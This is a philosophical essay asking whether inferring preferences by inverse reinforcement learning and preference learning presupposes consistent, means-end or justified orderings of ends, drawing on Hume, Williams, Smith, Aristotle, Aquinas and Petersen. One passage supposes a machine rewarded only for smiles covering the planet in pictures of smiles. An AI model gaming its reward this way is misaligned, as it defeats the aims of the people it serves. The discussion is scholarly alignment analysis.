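# Whether inferring human preferences from behaviour presupposes a rational ordering of ends

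## What is being asked: ends, preferences and three kinds of order

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Preference learning, a related family, asks people which of two options they like better and fits a scoring rule to their answers. Engineers use both when they want a machine to pursue an aim that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. Economists have done something very similar to IRL since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two traditions as versions of one project. In their account, both infer people's preferences by assuming that people are rational, meaning that their choices over time maximise an expected reward.

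Humeans, following David Hume, think reason can discover facts and means but cannot by itself establish what people should ultimately want. Their opponents think it can. If inferring people's preferences from behaviour requires treating their wants as rationally ordered, and Hume was right that reason does not order them, the inference may rest on a false assumption. Whether this worry is justified depends on what "rationally ordered" means, and it can mean at least three things.

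### Ana's evening

Ana has a free evening. She can practise the violin, visit her father or work paid overtime. An observer sees only which of these she does.

An end is whatever a person aims at, either an action (playing a concerto through) or a state of affairs (her father being less lonely). A means is something she does to bring an end about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses "means" broadly. Practising scales is a means to playing well because it causes better playing. Playing the first movement is a means to playing the concerto because it is part of the concerto, and buying a train ticket is a means to visiting her father because she can't get there without one. Philosophers call taking the means to one's ends instrumental rationality. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would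 be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no step towards quitting.

A final end, or ultimate end, is something a person wants for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. The same activity can be only a means for one person and a final end for another. Most people work overtime for the money, which they want for something else, but Ana might work it because she likes the office when it is quiet. An activity can also be both at once. She might practise an instrument because she has an exam and because she enjoys playing.

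A preference is a comparison. Ana prefers practising to visiting if she rates practising higher, and she can do so without claiming that practising is better from an impersonal standpoint. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar definition and describes a long argument over whether a preference is a state of mind or just a pattern in what someone chooses. Many economists have leaned towards the second view. Treating a preference as a state of mind is useful here because an observer can then see Ana's choice correctly and still be wrong about what she prefers.

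A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. If Ana ranks practising over visiting and visiting over overtime, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and −5, because so far only their order matters. To give the gaps between them a meaning, an observer would have to look at how she chooses between gambles. The numbers are not amounts of pleasure, although economists once used "utility" in that sense.

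### What the two methods take in and put out

Choices that unfold over time need a few more terms. A state is the situation Ana is in, so far as it bears on her choice: it is Tuesday, the exam is ten days off, the bank balance is low. An action is what she does there. A policy is a rule that says what she does in each state, perhaps with probabilities attached. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and the observer models Ana as trying to make the sum of those numbers over time large. Usually the model shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that what she tries to maximise is the expected value of

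$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action on evening $t$.

Rewards are easy to confuse with a ranking of tonight's options, but the two can differ because tonight's choice affects later rewards. Suppose practising carries a reward of 3 each evening and overtime a reward of 1, but overtime tonight pays for a lesson tomorrow with a reward of 6. With γ at 0.9, practising twice comes to 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, while working and then taking the lesson comes to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. So Ana works tonight, although overtime has the lowest reward of the three activities. An observer who inferred her rewards directly from tonight's choice would wrongly conclude that overtime has a higher reward than practising.

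IRL runs this reasoning in reverse. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The input is a record of states and actions, such as notes on how things stood and what Ana did on each of forty evenings. In the usual set-up, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) follows, the observer also knows how actions lead from one state to the next, and only the reward is unknown. The output is a reward function under which the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to do well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model had 360 million parameters, and its recommended routes improved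 on the earlier ones by 16 to 24 per cent on the developers' measure of quality.

Preference learning takes in comparisons. Each record has a context, the option the person preferred and the option they rejected: exam ten days off, practising, visiting. The output is a score for every option in every context, which the observer can use to predict comparisons that nobody has put to Ana. Most systems connect scores to answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option $y$ to option $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

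$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If the gap is 1, the higher-scoring option has about a 73 per cent chance, and if it is 2, about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score leaves these chances the same, so, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes, the data determine the scores only up to a constant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard procedure for language models, in which developers fit scores in this way to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce answers that score well.

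Both methods output single numbers, which already involves an assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that IRL and preference learning both assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and "larger than" can't form a cycle. The format of the output therefore imposes some kind of order, whatever Ana is like.

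### Three kinds of order

A consistent ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, Ana ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks one option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she also ranks the first at least as high as the third. For example, if she ranks practising at least as high as visiting, and visiting at least as high as overtime, she must rank practising at least as high as overtime. A utility function can match her ranking exactly only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Neither property depends on why she ranks the options as she does, or whether she should.

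In a means-end ordering, a person wants some things for the sake of others. Ana works overtime for the money, wants the money for a better violin, and wants the violin in order to play well. Someone who knows all this may still be unable to tell which of two evenings she would rather have.

A justified ordering is a ranking of ends that reason supports, so that anyone who ranks them otherwise is mistaken. If reason supports putting a sick father above one more evening of practising scales, Ana is mistaken if she puts the scales first, however well her preferences fit together. On the Humean view, reason by itself supplies no such ranking of final ends.

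Philosophers often separate structural requirements, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together, from substantive ones, which concern what there is reason to do. Consistency and taking the means to one's ends are structural matters, while justification is substantive. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, report that most Humeans and most of their Kantian opponents accept some requirements of coherence. The dispute with Hume is therefore mainly about justified ordering. Some philosophers, however, think that structural requirements are a myth and that coherence is just a side effect of responding properly to reasons.

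Small changes to Ana's case show that the three kinds of order are distinct. Suppose first that she enjoys all three activities for their own sake, and none as a means to another. She consistently ranks practising first, visiting her father second and overtime third, even though she knows that he is dying and that this is the last evening on which he will recognise her. Her ordering is consistent and has no means-end structure, but most people who believe that reason can rank ends would say she has ranked these wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a starker case, in which a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and he knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits perfectly with everything else he wants, but on a theory that grounds reasons in what is actually valuable, he still ought not to press it.

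Now suppose that the only thing Ana wants for its own sake is to humiliate her brother at the family concert in June. She practises to outplay him, visits her father because he hands out the solos, and works overtime to pay for a better instrument. Yet when she compares evenings two at a time, she prefers practising to visiting, visiting to overtime, and overtime to practising, because she worries about something different in each comparison. These preferences are circular, so no utility function fits them. Perhaps she ought to rank the evenings consistently, since one of them must do the most for her single end, but she can fail to do so and still want each for the sake of the humiliation. Her ordering is therefore only means-end, unless reason can be shown to support her spiteful end.

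Justified ordering is the hardest of the three to isolate. Suppose again that Ana values all three activities for their own sake, and that reason supports putting her father and her music above overtime but does not rank the two against each other. Neither is better and they are not equally good, which makes them incomparable. Ana's ranking matches this. She puts both above overtime and has no preference between them, not even a tie. Her ranking is the one that reason supports, but it is incomplete and so fails the definition of a consistent ordering. Philosophers who think that reason ranks or ties every pair of ends will say that this case is impossible and that a justified ordering is always consistent as well. Some philosophers also try to derive what a person has reason to do from full coherence among her attitudes. If they succeed, the gap between coherence and justification is narrower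 than the case of the dying father suggests.

In all three variants the observer might write down the same thing: on Tuesday, Ana practised.

### Four tasks

"Presupposes" is as ambiguous as "rational". People infer preferences for at least four tasks, and an ordering might be necessary for one and irrelevant to another.

One question is whether Ana can have goals at all if her preferences form no order. Describing her goals differs from describing her behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that a statistical summary of what people do needs no assumption of rationality, and neither does imitation learning, in which a program copies a person's policy. What having an aim involves matters only when we attribute one to Ana, as in "Ana wants to play well", and not when we report that she practises on six free evenings in ten.

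Another task is identifying Ana's goals from her behaviour. Her goals are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together rule out all descriptions of them but one, or rule out enough for the purpose. Ana's diary could look the same for months whether she practises because she loves the music or because she dreads her teacher.

Inferred preferences are also used to predict what people will do in new circumstances, such as what Ana will do if overtime pay doubles or her father moves abroad. These predictions assume that preferences stay the same when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which have long been among the highest in the world and have varied so little that nobody could tell directly from past data what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market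 would behave under others. In their model, a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

The last task is deciding how to help. Suppose the observer is a scheduling program with permission to book Ana's evenings. Its designers have to decide what counts as a good result for her, which they can't do just by forecasting her choices accurately. She may visit her father out of duty, even though it leaves her worse off, or practise for an exam that the school has cancelled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cases of both sorts in its discussion of welfare. People's choices reflect concerns well beyond their own good, so it is hard to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. The Danish study used one set of estimated preferences both to predict what people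 would buy and to measure how well off they would be. This is normal practice in economics, but measuring welfare, unlike forecasting, requires the premise that getting what they prefer is good for people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make some of the same distinctions. They criticise the use of utility functions to model people, to define rationality and to specify what an AI system should serve, with different objections to each use. They argue that utility functions miss systematic errors when used to model people. They also see problems with using utility functions to decide what a system should serve when a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts.

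Three kinds of order and four tasks give twelve combinations, and the answer may differ between them. A Humean can accept that some task needs a consistent ordering or a means-end ordering, since neither requires reason to choose anyone's final ends. But if a task needed a justified ordering, a Humean would have to give up either the task or the Humean view.

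## Hume's case that reason cannot set final ends

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacked the idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that virtue lies in letting reason win. By a passion he meant any desire, aversion or emotion, including mild ones. He gave two independent arguments that reason and passion do not conflict in this way, one about what moves people to act and the other about what can be true or false.

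### What moves people, and what can be false

Hume's argument about motives divides reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and one about causes and effects, which people know from experience. Arithmetic alone motivates nobody. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, so the arithmetic affects what he does only through a belief about what the money will achieve. Beliefs about causes and effects also fail to motivate people who care about neither the cause nor the effect. Suppose Ana learns that a train stops in her father's town. This gives her a motive to catch it only if she wants to see him or wants something else the train could bring her. The impulse comes from that desire, and reasoning only directs it towards catching the train.

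Hume then adds that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. To restrain a passion, reason would have to produce a contrary impulse, and if it could do that, it could also move a person without any passion, which he has just denied. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions."

This argument depends heavily on the division it starts from. If there were another kind of reasoning, about what to pursue, whose conclusions moved anyone who followed it properly, Hume would have left it out. Korsgaard (1986) pressed this point in *Skepticism about practical reason*, arguing that doubts about whether reason can motivate presuppose doubts about whether reason has any content that could guide action. On her view, if reason has such content, being rational means responding to it, so someone who isn't moved by it is being irrational. She seems right that the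 argument about motives cannot stand alone, but her objection doesn't supply the missing content, and a Humean can reasonably ask what it is.

Hume's other argument, which doesn't mention motives, starts from the claim that passions don't represent anything. He calls a passion "an original existence", not a copy of anything else. When he is angry, he writes, he no more refers to some other thing than when he is thirsty, ill or over five feet tall. Being contrary to reason means misrepresenting something, so a passion can't be contrary to reason.

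Taken literally, the premise is hard to believe. Ana's anger is about her brother and something she thinks he did, whereas her height isn't about anything. Later Humeans have mostly given up the premise and looked for a better explanation of why a desire cannot be false.

Hume allows two senses in which people may call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a false belief, as when Ana wants to do well in an exam and practises for it, unaware that the school has cancelled it. Or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end, as when Ana tries to visit her father by boarding a train that doesn't stop in his town. In a passage that Moore and Gottlieb use for teaching in *Reasonable preferences*, one man makes both errors. He sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly thinks it will be delicious, and tries to reach it in the wrong way. Hume adds that these are the only two errors the man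 could make. Even here, the fault strictly lies in the judgment, not the passion. Once the man is convinced that the fruit is nasty, his longing stops without a struggle.

Hume deliberately chooses extreme examples of preferences that are not contrary to reason. A man may prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, choose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, or prefer what he admits is his lesser good. The last example matters most here because it implies that reason does not require prudence any more than it requires morality. If Ana practised scales on the last evening her dying father would recognise her, that would not be contrary to reason either, provided she knew the facts. Hume could still condemn her, but on his account the condemnation would express his feelings rather than report an error in hers.

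Hume thinks people often feel that reason is restraining them because some passions are calm. Kindness to children, the love of life and a general desire for good produce so little felt emotion that people mistake them for reasoning. What we call strength of mind is the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones. So a Humean can describe Ana turning down a party to practise without treating reason as a rival to her desires. Hume also noticed a difficulty for anyone who tries to infer motives from conduct. Whether the calm or the violent passion prevails depends on character and mood, which makes it very hard to judge what people will do when their motives conflict.

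### Where the question "why?" runs out

Twelve years later, *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, added an argument from the way people explain themselves. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, works for money, and wants money because it buys pleasure, where the chain also ends. Hume argues that such chains cannot go on for ever, so people must desire something for its own sake, and that it appeals to them through sentiment alone.

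If nobody can give an endless series of reasons, and the series doesn't loop back on itself, then some ends are final, but the regress doesn't show that sentiment picks them. Proofs in geometry also stop somewhere, and few people infer that accepting an axiom is a matter of taste. An opponent can say that the man who hates pain has recognised by reason that pain is bad. To rule that out, Hume has to go back to the arguments of the *Treatise*. The regress also leaves open how many final ends a person has and how they compare. If the man hates pain and loves pleasure, he has at least two, and nothing in the chain of answers settles how much pain he would accept for how much pleasure. So he can have a means-end ordering without yet having a consistent ordering of his final ends.

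### Beliefs that should fit the world, desires that the world should fit

The most influential repair of Hume's claim about passions uses the idea of direction of fit. Beliefs are meant to match the world, while desires are meant to get the world to match them. For example, Ana believes that her father is at home, and she wants him to be less lonely. If a neighbour tells her he is out, she ought to give up the belief. If she finds that he is as lonely as ever, she has no reason to give up the desire, and may well have a reason to visit him. On this account, a desire can be about something without being true or false.

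In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) turned the contrast into an argument. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and any such state is a desire. Therefore every reason that moves someone to act includes a desire, and the person's beliefs contribute only the means. Smith explains the two directions of fit in terms of dispositions. A belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it to be true tends to persist and disposes the person to make it true.

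Both steps have drawn objections. Hopes and wishes also have the direction of fit that Smith assigns to desires, and he responds, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, by restating the theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a broader class. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* concedes that "desire" is close to a technical term here for whatever motivates, which makes the conclusion easier to defend but less interesting. Other philosophers posit "besires", single states with both directions of fit. A conviction that cruelty is wrong might be one, since it seems both to describe cruelty and to discourage people from it. The dispositional definition also has a difficulty, because a contrary fact does not affect Ana's belief until she notices it, and noticing a fact is very like believing it.

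A more serious limit is that Smith's argument shows only that a desire is present whenever someone acts, not where the desire came from. If Ana could reason her way to a new final end from facts alone, Smith's premises could all still be true, but Hume would be wrong about ends. Neil Sinhababu therefore defends two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, and no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire was among its premises. Only the second claim rules out reason setting ends, and direction of fit doesn't help establish it.

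Smith is a Humean about motives, but he lets reason correct people's desires. Copp (1997) reports in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that Smith ties what people have reason to do to what they would want if they were fully rational, a link Copp rejects. How much correction this link permits depends on what "fully rational" requires. If it required only true beliefs and sound calculation, Smith would be close to Hume. But he asks for more, including desires that are coherent as a whole, and he expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires. If they did, the result would be a justified ordering of ends.

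### Gin, petrol and the limits of deliberation

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams takes a middle position. On the "internal" view he defends, a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach the decision to do it through sound deliberation from motives they already have. These motives include desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotion, and they need not be selfish.

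Williams's best-known case shows what "sound" excludes. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he drinks it, we can still explain his action as done for a reason, and he acted rationally given his false belief. An observer who saw him pour the drink and concluded that he likes petrol would be badly mistaken. He has two desires, one for gin and one for what is in this bottle, and correcting his belief removes only the second.

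So far this is Hume's exception for false beliefs, but Williams's idea of deliberation covers much more than finding means. People work out how to satisfy two desires by doing one thing before the other. They ask which of two conflicting projects matters more to them, without assuming that both provide amounts of the same good. They decide what an entertaining evening would consist of, given that they want one. Someone who imagines concretely what getting what he wants would be like may also stop wanting it, or start wanting something new. Williams sees no fixed boundary between this kind of reasoning and inspiration or conversion, and he thinks a theory should preserve that vagueness.

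Williams does draw a limit, using the example of Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that a reason must be capable of explaining an action, and nothing explains Owen's enlisting unless it motivates him. For the family's claim to be true, Owen would have to come to believe it and acquire the motive through rational deliberation, not because his family's rhetoric moved him. But by hypothesis he has no motive from which to start deliberating. Williams allows that the family may call Owen selfish or ungrateful, but he thinks calling him irrational is bluff.

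Korsgaard's objection applies here too. Williams assumes that deliberation has to start from a motive the person already has, and anyone who thinks reason can direct people to ends will deny this. His account does narrow the dispute, though. Both sides can agree that thinking changes what people want, sometimes a great deal. They disagree about whether it would lead every rational person to certain ends, whatever motives they started with.

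Hume, Williams and Smith would differ over Ana's choice about spending the evening with her dying father. If she knows the facts and has chosen suitable means, Hume has no correction to offer. Williams would say that she has a reason to visit if vividly imagining her father's evening would make her want to, even if she has never tried to imagine it. If imagining it would not move her, and nothing else she cares about would lead her to visit, he would say she has no reason to. Smith asks what she would want if she were fully rational, and he expects other fully rational people to agree with the answer. All three could claim to describe what Ana would want on reflection, but they mean very different things by "on reflection".

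### Must a Humean believe that people ought to take the means?

People often summarise Hume's view as the advice to take the means to your ends, whatever your ends are. In *Against all reason?*, Finlay (2009) sets out an objection to this that he attributes to Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard. According to the objection, the "ought" in "you ought to take the means to your ends" cannot depend on a desire to take the means, because people without that desire would then be exempt, and nobody thinks they are. But if it depends on no desire, then reason alone imposes at least one requirement, and a Humean who accepts that requirement needs a principled ground for rejecting others.

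Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, goes further and argues that the principle cannot stand alone, because people can be required to take the means to their ends only if some norms direct them to adopt certain ends. For example, if Ana has an end she has no reason to pursue and learns how to achieve it, she could either take the means or drop the end, and it is unclear why either would be a mistake.

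Hume may never have accepted the instrumental norm. The person in his second exception picks bad means because he is wrong about causes. Hume does not mention someone who wants an end and knows the right means but does nothing. He also denies that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good is contrary to reason. In "Was Hume a Humean?" (1995), Elijah Millgram concluded that Hume was sceptical about all practical reason. In the same year, Hampton also denied that Hume held an instrumental norm. If they are right, the objection does not apply to Hume, only to later Humeans who want the norm.

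A Humean who gives up the norm still has to explain why wanting an end moves people towards the means. Nagel thought this was more puzzling than it looks. Thirst might explain why someone drinks, but it doesn't by itself explain why he puts a coin in a vending machine. He also needs to know about money and vending machines, and we still need an account of how that knowledge combines with thirst to produce the action. A Humean might reply that human minds happen to work that way. Korsgaard answers that we could then imagine a being who works out the means to its ends and feels no pull towards them, or even one who is drawn to whatever it thinks will defeat its ends. If our minds are just one possibility among these, it seems to be luck that we respond in the one way that makes sense.

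In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay (2008) denies that the being Korsgaard describes is possible. He builds on Donald Davidson's point that someone who flips a switch to turn on the light does one thing under two descriptions, so wanting to turn on the light is already wanting to flip the switch. Finlay objects that this works only when the end is an action and the means is part of it. A person can also want the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series, or want to own a watch, and these ends are not actions. Finlay proposes instead that to desire an end is to be motivated towards making it so. He analyses this motivation as mental activity aimed at bringing the end about. Someone who felt no motivation towards what he believed to be the means would therefore not desire the end. Finlay finds a precedent in Hume's remark that the love of gain "must necessarily" redirect itself when people see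 that restraint will serve it better.

Finlay's account seems to answer the question about motivation well, but it leaves the question about obligation largely unresolved. If everyone who desires an end has some motivation to take the means, nobody violates the norm by lacking that motivation entirely. But many people are motivated too weakly, such as a smoker who wants to quit but buys another packet. The account implies that he has some motivation to walk past the shop, but not that he is irrational when he gives in to the craving. This may not matter for inferring ends from behaviour, which requires only a dependable connection between wanting something and moving towards it. Whether the smoker ought to have walked past becomes a pressing question only when someone proposes to help him.

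### Whether anything could learn a final value

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, restates Hume's point, which he also traces to Aristotle, as an argument about learning. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It learned to value its queen more than its knights, but it would still give up the queen to win. Nothing it learned changed its final value, which was winning.

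Petersen argues that no system could learn a new final value. A change counts as learning only if it isn't arbitrary. If a blow to the head happened to improve someone's thinking, he would not have learned anything. Learning relies on feedback, which measures the gap between how a system is doing and how it should be doing. To learn a new final value, a system would therefore have to measure the old one against some further standard. That standard would then have been the real final value all along, and the value that changed would have been only a means to it.

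He tests the argument on a design by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine considers many candidate utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one. It then scores a possible world $w$ by the weighted average

$$\hat U(w) = \sum_i U_i(w)\, P(\nu(U_i) \mid w)$$

where $\nu(U_i)$ means that candidate $U_i$ satisfies a fixed "value criterion". The criterion might be to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in a sealed envelope. As the machine learns more about Bostrom, its guesses about the contents change, but its final goal of doing what the envelope asks does not. Petersen treats inverse reinforcement learning in the same way. A machine with the fixed goal of doing what humans would find most rewarding can learn from their behaviour what that is.

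Petersen's answer is that final values can start out vague. Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seems to exchange the goal of hoarding wealth for that of spreading good cheer. Perhaps he wanted happiness throughout and changed his mind about what it consists of. Petersen is willing to call this learning a final value, since Scrooge makes a vague end more specific. Scrooge is guided by coherence, much like someone planning tables at a wedding, who may move any guest to leave the whole arrangement with as few tensions as possible. In the same way, a person who cannot reach some grapes may look for a ladder or stop wanting them, depending on what else he believes and wants.

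Petersen would build a vague final value into a machine by blending many simple ones. A machine rewarded only for smiles might cover the planet in pictures of smiles. If it is also rewarded for laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness and the absence of coercion, with constraints on how these trade off, it may eventually hypothesize that one thing underlies them all. Petersen calls such blended values "miktotelic".

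The difficulty lies in how the simple values are combined, as Petersen's own example shows. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents scores for research, comfort and culture, giving Harvard 7, 8 and 4 and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. Simple addition favours Columbia by 20 to 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. The result depends on the weights, so Petersen needs to explain what fixes them. He suggests that people agonise over such choices because they think one combination really would be better for them, and that their thinking so makes there be a further value, something like happiness, blended out of the simple ones. But agonising shows only that people think there is an answer, and they might agonise just as much if there were none.

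His argument goes further than Hume's regress in one direction, since it covers systems that never explain themselves, and it doesn't need Hume's theory of the passions. But it assumes too quickly that an end measured against a standard is an instrument for that standard. Suppose Ana asks whether her devotion to the violin fits with her devotion to her father, and cuts back her practice as a result. She used fit as her standard, but she doesn't play the violin in order to have ends that fit. And even if every revision needs some standard, the same standard need not survive every revision. Ana might hold her devotion to her father fixed while she rethinks her music this year, then hold her music fixed while she rethinks her family duties next year. Over a decade she could revise every end she has, while always having some end to judge the others by.

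Petersen comes close to conceding Hume's point when he makes coherence the standard for judging goals. He calls maximal coherence the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable goal, but admits that no agent could seek coherence for its own sake with nothing else to make coherent. He takes the question of whether people can deliberate "without an umpire" from Henry Richardson, who would not accept coherence as the umpire. The position that remains is close to Hume's, because learning has to begin with some values that were not learned. This is also true of the blending proposal, since evolution or a designer must provide the simple values and the rules for combining them.

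### What a Humean can say about consistency

Hume's arguments that reason cannot justify final ends do not show that people's ends are disorderly. Whether a person's preferences form a complete and transitive ranking is a question of fact about that person. A man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger may still rank all outcomes this way. If so, a utility function would fit his preferences as well as it fits those of a morally admirable person.

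It is less clear whether a Humean can criticise someone whose preferences are circular. If Ana prefers practising to visiting, visiting to overtime and overtime to practising, she need not have a false belief or have chosen bad means to an end, so neither of Hume's exceptions need apply to her. Many later Humeans nevertheless require preferences to be consistent, but John Broome argues that they cannot do this while leaving ends entirely to desire. A Humean who drops the requirement can still hope to find that Ana's preferences are consistent, but would have to establish this from her choices.

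## Accounts on which reason does order ends

Philosophers who reject Hume's view of ends disagree about what reason contributes. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas thought that everything a person wants serves a single final end. More recent philosophers have argued that we use reason to work out what our vague ends amount to, that anyone who values anything must also value human beings, or that some things, such as pain, give everyone a reason to care about them. These accounts differ greatly in how fully they would order a person's ends.

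### One last end

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins with crafts. Bridle-makers serve riders, and cavalrymen ride to carry out a general's strategy, whose end is victory. People pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher, so the higher ends are preferable. Aristotle then turns to life as a whole. Suppose we want one thing for its own sake and everything else for its sake. Suppose also that we do not choose everything for the sake of something further, since then the series would never stop and our desire would be "empty and vain". He concludes that this one thing must be the chief good.

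Aristotle thinks the chief good is happiness. People want wealth and flutes only for what they can do with them. They want honour, pleasure and virtue for themselves, but also because they expect these to make them happier. Nobody wants happiness for the sake of anything else. Happiness is also self-sufficient, meaning that it is enough by itself to make a life lack nothing. Aristotle therefore doesn't count it as one good among others, since adding even a small good to it would then make it more desirable. He admits that calling happiness the chief good sounds like a platitude. The same man may identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. So Aristotle adds an argument from function. Just as a good flute-player plays well, a good human life consists in doing well what is distinctive of human beings, which he takes to be activity guided by reason.

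Aquinas defends a stronger claim in *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the ethical part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that nobody can have two last ends, because a last end is what a person wants as their complete good, and if there were two, each would leave something else to want. He says that writers who listed pleasure, tranquillity, natural blessings and virtue as last ends meant a single good made up of all four. He also argues that people want everything else for the sake of this end, including jokes and games, which do the player good by giving pleasure or rest. He adds that people need not think of their last end whenever they act, just as a traveller need not think of the destination at every step.

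An obvious objection is that chains of reasons can end in different places. Ana's reasons for working overtime end in playing the violin well, and her reasons for catching the train end in her father being less lonely. Even if every chain has a last member, it does not follow that they all have the same one. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) criticised the Aristotelian proof of a final end, but kept the more modest conclusion that some chains of reasons must occur if people act intentionally at all. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, lists her with Peter Geach, J. L. Ackrill and Stephen Darwall among those who find this fallacy in Aristotle. Aquinas's argument does not show that all chains end in the same thing either, because he defines a last end as a complete good, and a chain can stop at something that is good for its own sake but far from complete.

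Vranas thinks that Aristotle is innocent of this particular mistake. Write $Pxy$ for "people pursue $x$ because of $y$". On Vranas's reading Aristotle has two separate premises:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; Pyx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists x\,\forall y\,(y \neq x \rightarrow \neg Pxy)$$

The formula on the left means that people pursue every end because of some one end, and the formula on the right means that there is an end people do not pursue because of any other. Neither implies the other, but together they imply that there is exactly one last end. Call the end on the left $a$. People pursue every other end because of $a$, so only $a$ can be the end that satisfies the formula on the right. No second end $b$ can be last in the same way, because people would then pursue $a$ because of $b$.

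The proof is valid, so the dispute is now entirely about the left-hand premise. Aristotle supports that premise with his hierarchy of crafts, which he traces up to politics, but Ana's visits to her father don't clearly belong to any master craft. Vranas also finds a smaller gap, which is that a finite chain has no last member if it is a circle, as when someone exercises to stay fit for work, works to pay for the gym, and pays for the gym in order to exercise. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* interprets Aristotle as describing one branching tree of activities while leaving open that there are other trees, each with its own highest end. This interpretation clears him of the fallacy by giving up the claim that all activities share a single highest end.

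The best reply on Aquinas's behalf, which concedes less, is in Horner's *The Seeds of Virtue* (2000). It borrows Scott MacDonald's distinction between weak ultimate ends, each of which is enough to explain a single chain and of which a person can have several, and a strong ultimate end, which unifies all of a person's motives. Horner argues that a fully rational person needs a strong ultimate end, because unrelated ends would divide the person's motives. That end can consist of things like music and family, rather than being something further alongside them, provided that they form an ordered whole with a point of its own. Hardie's *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965) describes a similar "inclusive end". Anyone can notice that pursuing one thing too keenly may mean losing others they care about, and in noticing this they are, at least occasionally, planning their own life.

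Horner and Hardie are right that Ana has to fit all her ends into one week. But a plan that fits her ends together is not itself a further end that they serve, and Horner explicitly asks for more than a good fit. He offers "flourishing", which at this stage he treats as a placeholder for an end that still needs specifying. If someone tells Ana that her music and her father's company both belong to her flourishing, she still doesn't know how to divide her week between them.

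Aristotle and Aquinas both claim that ends have a means-end ordering with a single end at the top, and that they also have a justified ordering. Aquinas separates the concept of a last end, which he thinks everyone shares, from the thing in which a person looks for it, such as riches or pleasure. He writes that everyone enjoys sweetness, but some prefer wine and others honey, and the sweetest thing is whatever a person with the best taste enjoys most. Similarly, the most complete good is the one that a person with well-disposed affections wants. An observer could therefore know where Ana looks for happiness without knowing whether she is right to look there.

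### Ranking goods or maximising preferences

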